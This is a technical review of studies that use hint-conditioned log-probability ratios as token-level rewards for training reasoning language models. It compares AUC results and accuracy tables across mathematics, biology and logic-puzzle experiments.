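| Next token | Probability | Chance of success afterwards | Probability given success | Probability given failure | Log-ratio |
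|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 70% | 0.875 | 0.5625 | +0.44 |
| B | 0.25 | 30% | 0.125 | 0.4375 | −1.25 |

The log-odds of success start at 0.41. Token A raises them to 0.85 and token B lowers them to −0.85, and these changes match the last column.

In *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026) use this identity, from earlier research on assigning credit in hindsight, to explain the appeal of hint-based scores. The identity ranks the possible next tokens correctly but distorts the size of their effects. Raising the chance of success from 1% to 10% gives a log-ratio of 2.40, while raising it from 50% to 90% gives only 2.20.

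### Why two written hints may not fit the identity

Prompting the model with a helpful or an unhelpful explanation may not produce the two distributions in the identity, P(v | success) and P(v | failure). P(v | success) covers all of the model's successful attempts, in proportion to how often each occurs. A written explanation usually describes one method, and the model may then give a low probability to the first step of another, equally good method. Similarly, P(v | failure) covers every mistake the model tends to make, while a misleading explanation usually contains one. The two explanations can also differ in length, format and the numbers they reveal.

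A simple check can expose a bad pair. The true distributions have to average back to the model's ordinary predictions:

P(v) = P(success) × P(v | success) + P(failure) × P(v | failure)

Every token's probability without a hint must therefore lie between its probabilities with the helpful and misleading hints. Suppose "Wait" has a probability of 0.20 with no hint, 0.05 with the helpful hint and 0.04 with the misleading one. No chance of success is consistent with these numbers, because 0.20 is not between 0.04 and 0.05. The log-ratio of the two hinted probabilities is still +0.22, so "Wait" would count as a small step toward success even though both hints make it much less likely.

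Looking only at a model's successful attempts multiplies the probability of each correct whole solution by 1 / P(success). If half of the attempts succeed, for example, that probability doubles. A hint that reproduced the true success distribution would therefore never make a correct solution less probable. But in two sets of solutions, Nguyen and colleagues found that the helpful hint lowered the total probability of more than 99% of the correct ones. In a separate measurement, the average change per token was −0.033 in correct solutions and −0.050 in incorrect ones.

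The output distribution of the model with the helpful hint was clearly not the success distribution. The score could still measure quality if the misleading hint lowered the probabilities by a similar amount, because the subtraction would cancel the shared decrease.

### Competition mathematics and biology

Nguyen and colleagues tested the subtraction with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for high-school students. For each attempt at a problem, another model received the problem, the attempt, a reference solution and the result of the automatic check. It then wrote one helpful explanation and one that was plausible but wrong.

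The resulting score had an AUC of 0.505 (95% interval 0.483 to 0.524). After a correction for length, the AUC was 0.474, meaning that incorrect solutions tended to score slightly higher. A judge model with the same inputs picked the better of two solutions in 51 of 54 cases, so the inputs contained the information needed to judge the solutions, but the log-ratio did not capture it.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a score that fails on whole solutions must also fail on single tokens. This is too strong, because they limited each token's credit to between −0.5 and 0.5 before averaging. If 100 sound tokens add 0.1 each and one fatal mistake subtracts 20, the solution's total is −10. With the limit, the total becomes +9.5, even though every token has the right sign. The limit probably isn't the main problem, though, because a related score that added up the differences over each solution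 reached only 0.55 among complete answers.

They then trained the model with the token scores. All five versions kept the outcome reward and added the token score to it in different ways:

| Training | Accuracy on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|
| Outcome reward alone | 64.2% |
| Outcome reward and token score, best version | 33.9% |
| Outcome reward and token score, worst version | 24.2% |

Each figure comes from a single training run and 120 answers, but gaps of 30 to 40 points are far beyond the sampling error and larger than one would expect from a little harmless noise. In three of the versions, the token score could change the size of the outcome reward but not its sign.

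The models trained with token scores finished nearly all their answers, while the model trained on outcomes alone ran out of space on 23% of its answers but still got far more right. The outcome reward may have led the model to reason longer, and the token scores may have prevented this. In a related run, 57% to 71% of the total token credit, ignoring signs, fell on the 10% of tokens where the model was least certain what to write next.

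On biology questions, the results were much better. Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on a set called SciKnowEval Biology, using the sentence "The correct answer is" followed by the answer as the hint. When the model answered directly, the AUC was 0.924 and training raised accuracy from 31.5% to 58.3%. When it reasoned first, the AUC was 0.813 and accuracy rose from 26.3% to 54.3%. They interpret the contrast as support for checking the AUC before training, but the experiments differ in almost everything:

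| | Competition mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Model | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3 8B |
| Hint | An explanation written for each attempt | The correct answer |
| Comparison in the score | Helpful hint against misleading hint | Hint against no hint |
| Numbers or answers in the helpful hint | Some values hidden | Answer shown |
| Role in training | Added to the outcome reward | The only training signal |
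| Baseline | Training on outcomes alone | The untrained model |
| Test | 30 problems, 4 answers each | 50 questions, 8 answers each |

Shen and colleagues partly supply the missing baseline. They also trained Qwen3 8B on SciKnowEval, where self-distillation clearly beat outcome reward, so the biology gain probably reflects more than the general effect of training.

The high AUC may come from the final answer rather than the reasoning. A hint that contains the answer makes that answer much more probable, so a solution that ends with it gets a high score on its last few tokens, regardless of the steps before them. The score could then identify correct solutions without showing which steps were useful. This would also help explain why the AUC was higher for direct answers, where the final answer makes up more of the text. Leaving the final answer out of the average would show how much of the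 0.924 remains.

### Feedback written from another solution

Feedback that a judge writes after seeing a solution shares subject matter with that solution. If the solution divides by 4, for example, feedback such as "do not divide by 4" changes the probability of that step. A high score may then mean only that the feedback matches the solution, whether the solution is right or wrong.

To remove this link, Nguyen and colleagues scored each solution with feedback written from a different solution to the same problem. The AUC was 0.588 with a solution's own feedback. With feedback from another solution, it was 0.512 for one kind of hint and 0.416 for hints that contrasted correct and incorrect facts. The modest signal at 0.588 may therefore have come from the match between solution and feedback. However, the interval around 0.588 extended down to 0.500, so there may have been little signal even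 with matched feedback.

Comparing only solutions to the same problem raised the figure from 0.416 to 0.587. This can happen if scores are higher on hard problems, where most solutions are wrong, but correct solutions still tend to score higher than wrong ones to the same problem. Since the pair score only compares answers to the same question, 0.587 is the more relevant figure. It is better than the chance average, but far too low for a reliable reward.

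Feedback borrowed from another solution may also warn about a mistake that appears only there, which does little to help find the mistake in this one. The test therefore removes some of the information that makes feedback useful, along with the match between text and feedback.

### RLCSD and identical templates

*RLCSD* reports much better results from the same kind of contrast. It first measures the style drift that a correct solution in the prompt causes, even when the model itself wrote the text being scored. It uses rules to sort tokens into mathematical ones, such as digits and operators, and stylistic ones, such as "Therefore", "Wait" and line breaks. Adding a correct solution changed the log-probability of stylistic tokens by an average of 0.263 in absolute value, compared with 0.083 for mathematical tokens.

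Part of this threefold gap may arise because some tokens are more predictable than others. Once a model has written "2 + 3 =", the next digit is almost certain with or without a hint, whereas a sentence can start in many ways. Comparing tokens that were equally uncertain without the hint would give a fairer measure of how much the hint favors style.

RLCSD tries to cancel the drift by using the same template for correct and incorrect hints. Both appear as a "Reference Solution", and both end with a line labeled "Correct final answer", even when the answer is wrong. The incorrect hints are the model's own failed attempts at the same problem. If the presence of any reference solution makes the model more direct, this happens under both hints and drops out of

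score = log P(token | correct solution) − log [average of P(token | incorrect solution) over four incorrect solutions].

The gap between stylistic and mathematical tokens was much smaller with this score. Nguyen and colleagues, by contrast, used a helpful template that hid some values and often included formatting instructions, and a misleading template that gave specific wrong numbers, so these differences remained after their subtraction.

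Averaging over failed attempts also brings the second term closer to P(v | failure), because the hints are a sample of the mistakes the model makes. With a single incorrect hint, chosen to be as unlike the attempt as possible, 51% of incorrect solutions got a positive average score, compared with fewer than 8% with four randomly chosen hints. The single hint was deliberately a bad case, so averaging must help less when the hints are ordinary.

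In the same analysis, 98.9% of correct solutions had a positive score. A correct solution with a positive score ranks above any incorrect solution with a negative score, so the AUC must have been above 0.9. The score can therefore be useful on mathematics even when a model scores its own text. But the correct hint again contains the final answer, so the score may partly reflect whether a solution's answer matches the hint, as in the biology test.

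The token score has a limited role in training. The outcome reward sets the direction, and the token score adds

0.5 × tanh(score / 1.3)

at the 20% to 30% of tokens where the contrast is largest. The function tanh keeps the addition between −0.5 and 0.5, and a further rule prevents it from reversing the outcome reward. The experiments with Qwen3 4B show what each part contributes, on competition mathematics and on puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth:

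| Training | Mathematics | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5% | 60.1% |
| Outcome reward alone | 77.0% | 63.1% |
| Outcome reward, correct hint against no hint | 74.8% | 61.5% |
| Outcome reward, correct hint against incorrect hints | 78.4% | 68.2% |
| Correct hint against incorrect hints, no outcome reward | 75.7% | 62.4% |

The incorrect hints matter, since the version without them did worse than outcome reward alone. The method in the last row is the closest to using the log-ratio by itself as a reward. On mathematics, it was barely better than no training, even though the model had written all the text and the templates matched.

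Across four models, the full method beat outcome reward by 0.1 to 1.4 points on mathematics and by 3.3 to 7.4 points on the puzzles. Chance could account for some of the mathematics gains because they are so small. The puzzle gains are more convincing, especially because they carried over to puzzles with more people than the training puzzles had.

The training rule does not easily explain the contrast with the AIME experiment, because three of Nguyen and colleagues' versions also combined the token score with the outcome reward under similar limits. The hints are a more likely cause, but the models and several training details also differ. Running RLCSD's hints through gpt-oss-20b would help show whether the hints are responsible.

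RLCSD never uses a solution as a hint for itself, because the model can then copy it and become almost certain of many tokens. Dropping this rule lowered accuracy to 76.8% on mathematics and 63.7% on the puzzles. This also bears on matching feedback, because scores for a model's own text can be less useful when the same text is already in the prompt.

### Whether words such as "Wait" are only style

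*RLCSD*'s measurement counts "Wait" as a style word, but Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information* that such words help a model solve hard problems. They compared Qwen3 4B with and without a verified solution in its prompt. The solution made words such as "Given" and "holds" more probable in the model's own text, and "Wait", "Maybe" and "Alternatively" less probable. A model has little reason to reconsider when it already has the answer, but may need to otherwise.

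They therefore reversed the sign of the log-ratio, so that training favors tokens that the hint makes less probable. With u for the log-ratio, the credit is

−½ × [log(1 + eᵘ) − log 2].

For a very negative u, this levels off at 0.35, so a few extreme tokens can't dominate. A switch also turns the credit off when the model with the hint becomes too certain. All the trained versions below use outcome reward, and the figures are averages over five mathematics tests:

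| Model | Outcome reward alone | With the ordinary log-ratio | With the reversed log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 51.3% | 45.9% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.4% | 30.6% | 65.7% |
| Qwen3 30B | 59.1% | 34.5% | 66.8% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 43.0% | 41.1% | 48.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 64.1% | 62.6% | 66.2% |

The reversed score helped all five models. It should have hurt them if the ordinary log-ratio measured the quality of each step. The limit and the switch also changed, and may account for some of the difference. Directly rewarding words such as "Wait" would show how much the hint itself contributes.

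These results make it harder to classify every change in "Wait" as style drift, because the word may be filler in one solution and start a necessary correction in another.

Discouraging such words may not be what harms the model, however. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) excluded words of reconsideration from the training loss, or gave them less weight. Neither change clearly improved accuracy, and the models used the words about as often as before. (This is not the group that optimized safe and harmful prompts.)

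*RLCSD* also has evidence about style when the scoring model didn't write the text. A small base model, Qwen3 1.7B, learned from the token probabilities of one of two 4-billion-parameter teachers. The instruction-tuned teacher solved 34.9% of the test problems, and its largest differences from the student were often on words such as "The", "If" and "Thus". The other teacher, which had only light training in mathematics, solved 32.5%, and its largest differences were more often on digits and symbols. The student reached 15.7% with the instruction-tuned teacher and 20.7% with the lightly trained one. A different model can therefore be a useful scorer, and a similar style may matter more than a somewhat higher test score.

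### Whether the hint has to be right

If hints work by explaining the problem, a wrong answer or an irrelevant solution should help much less than a correct one. The evidence for this is mixed, and most of it comes from comparing one hint with no hint, without any outcome reward.

Some of the apparent benefit of hints has nothing to do with them. Qwen3 can answer directly or write out a long chain of reasoning first. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, had the reasoning mode score answers that the model wrote in direct mode. Across three sizes of Qwen3, training on these scores raised accuracy from 53.5% to 56.2% when the scoring copy saw a full solution. With no hint at all, accuracy still reached 55.4%. Most of the gain came from the difference between the modes. (Despite the shared surname, this isn't the group behind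 contrastive decoding.)

Li and colleagues then used the same mode on both sides and varied the hint. The table shows the average change in accuracy over five models, with training on the first 256 or 1,024 tokens of each answer:

| Hint | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full solution | +0.9 points | −1.0 |
| Solution to an unrelated problem | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| Correct answer alone | −3.7 | −5.0 |

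An irrelevant solution did less harm than the correct answer. Replacing correct answers with wrong ones changed the results by amounts small enough to be chance. Qwen3 1.7B rose from 34.0% to 39.9% with correct whole-number answers, and to 40.8% or 42.2% with two kinds of wrong answers. Olmo 3 7B fell from 63.5% to 57.4% with correct answers, and to 56.9% or 58.9% with wrong ones. Nguyen and colleagues describe a similar finding by another group, in which even a deliberately corrupted solution to a different problem kept much of the benefit.

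A hint's content still has some effect. Zhang and colleagues built a set of 5,319 problems with six forms of hint, from the bare answer to a full reasoning trace, all ending in the same correct answer. They tested the direct and reasoning modes of Qwen3 1.7B, as in the comparison above. After 100 steps, accuracy had risen by 1.8 points without a hint, by 1.7 with a wrong answer and by 3.1 with a polished solution. The polished solution's 1.3-point advantage over no hint was not statistically significant after correcting for testing six hints at once. But when they replaced the correct solution or its key points with the same kind of text from another problem, accuracy fell by about 2 points.

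These findings are compatible with the contrast between correct and incorrect hints. If a right and a wrong hint change a model in mostly the same way, RLCSD's subtraction is supposed to remove that shared change. But the findings also suggest that the part of the change specific to correctness is small, so a slight mismatch between the templates could outweigh it.

A larger difference between the hinted and unhinted model doesn't mean the hint is better either. Li and colleagues measured ten models and found an average KL divergence per token of 0.016 for a bare answer, 0.108 for a full solution and 0.179 for a solution with a long reasoning trace. Yet adding the trace lowered Qwen3 1.7B's post-training accuracy from 35.3% to 30.8%. The differences were also concentrated near the start of each answer. For the same number of training tokens, using the first 256 tokens of each answer gave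 better results than using the last 256.

In *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Davion and Rui (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B with hints in the form of worked solutions, feedback or rephrased questions, each written either by a larger model or by Qwen2.5 itself. Changing the kind of hint typically changed the trained model's per-token KL divergence from the original model by a factor of 7.2, compared with 1.4 for changing the hint's author. But on one set of logic questions, worked solutions from different authors led to accuracies up to 42 points apart with almost the same divergence.

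### Short answers and long reasoning from the same model

Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that the log-probability gap can fail to measure quality even on text the model wrote itself. They measured how much adding a full reasoning trace to the prompt as a hint changed the average log-probability of Qwen3 1.7B's own answers, and compared correct with incorrect answers to the same problem. The change favored correct answers when the model had answered directly, but incorrect ones when it had reasoned at length. The model, problems and hints were the same in both cases.

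The effect of training also reversed. After 50 steps, learning from scores on short direct answers improved the model for all three hints tested, while learning from scores on long reasoning made it worse for all three. A second model, SmolLM3 3B, showed the same reversal with full traces as hints.

The long answers differed from the direct ones in reasoning mode as well as length, and training used all of a direct answer but only the first 1,024 tokens of a long one. The measured part of a long answer may also have ended before the final result, which would remove any boost from a matching answer. Scoring both kinds of text through the final answer, and then again without it, would show whether the reversal comes from the reasoning itself.
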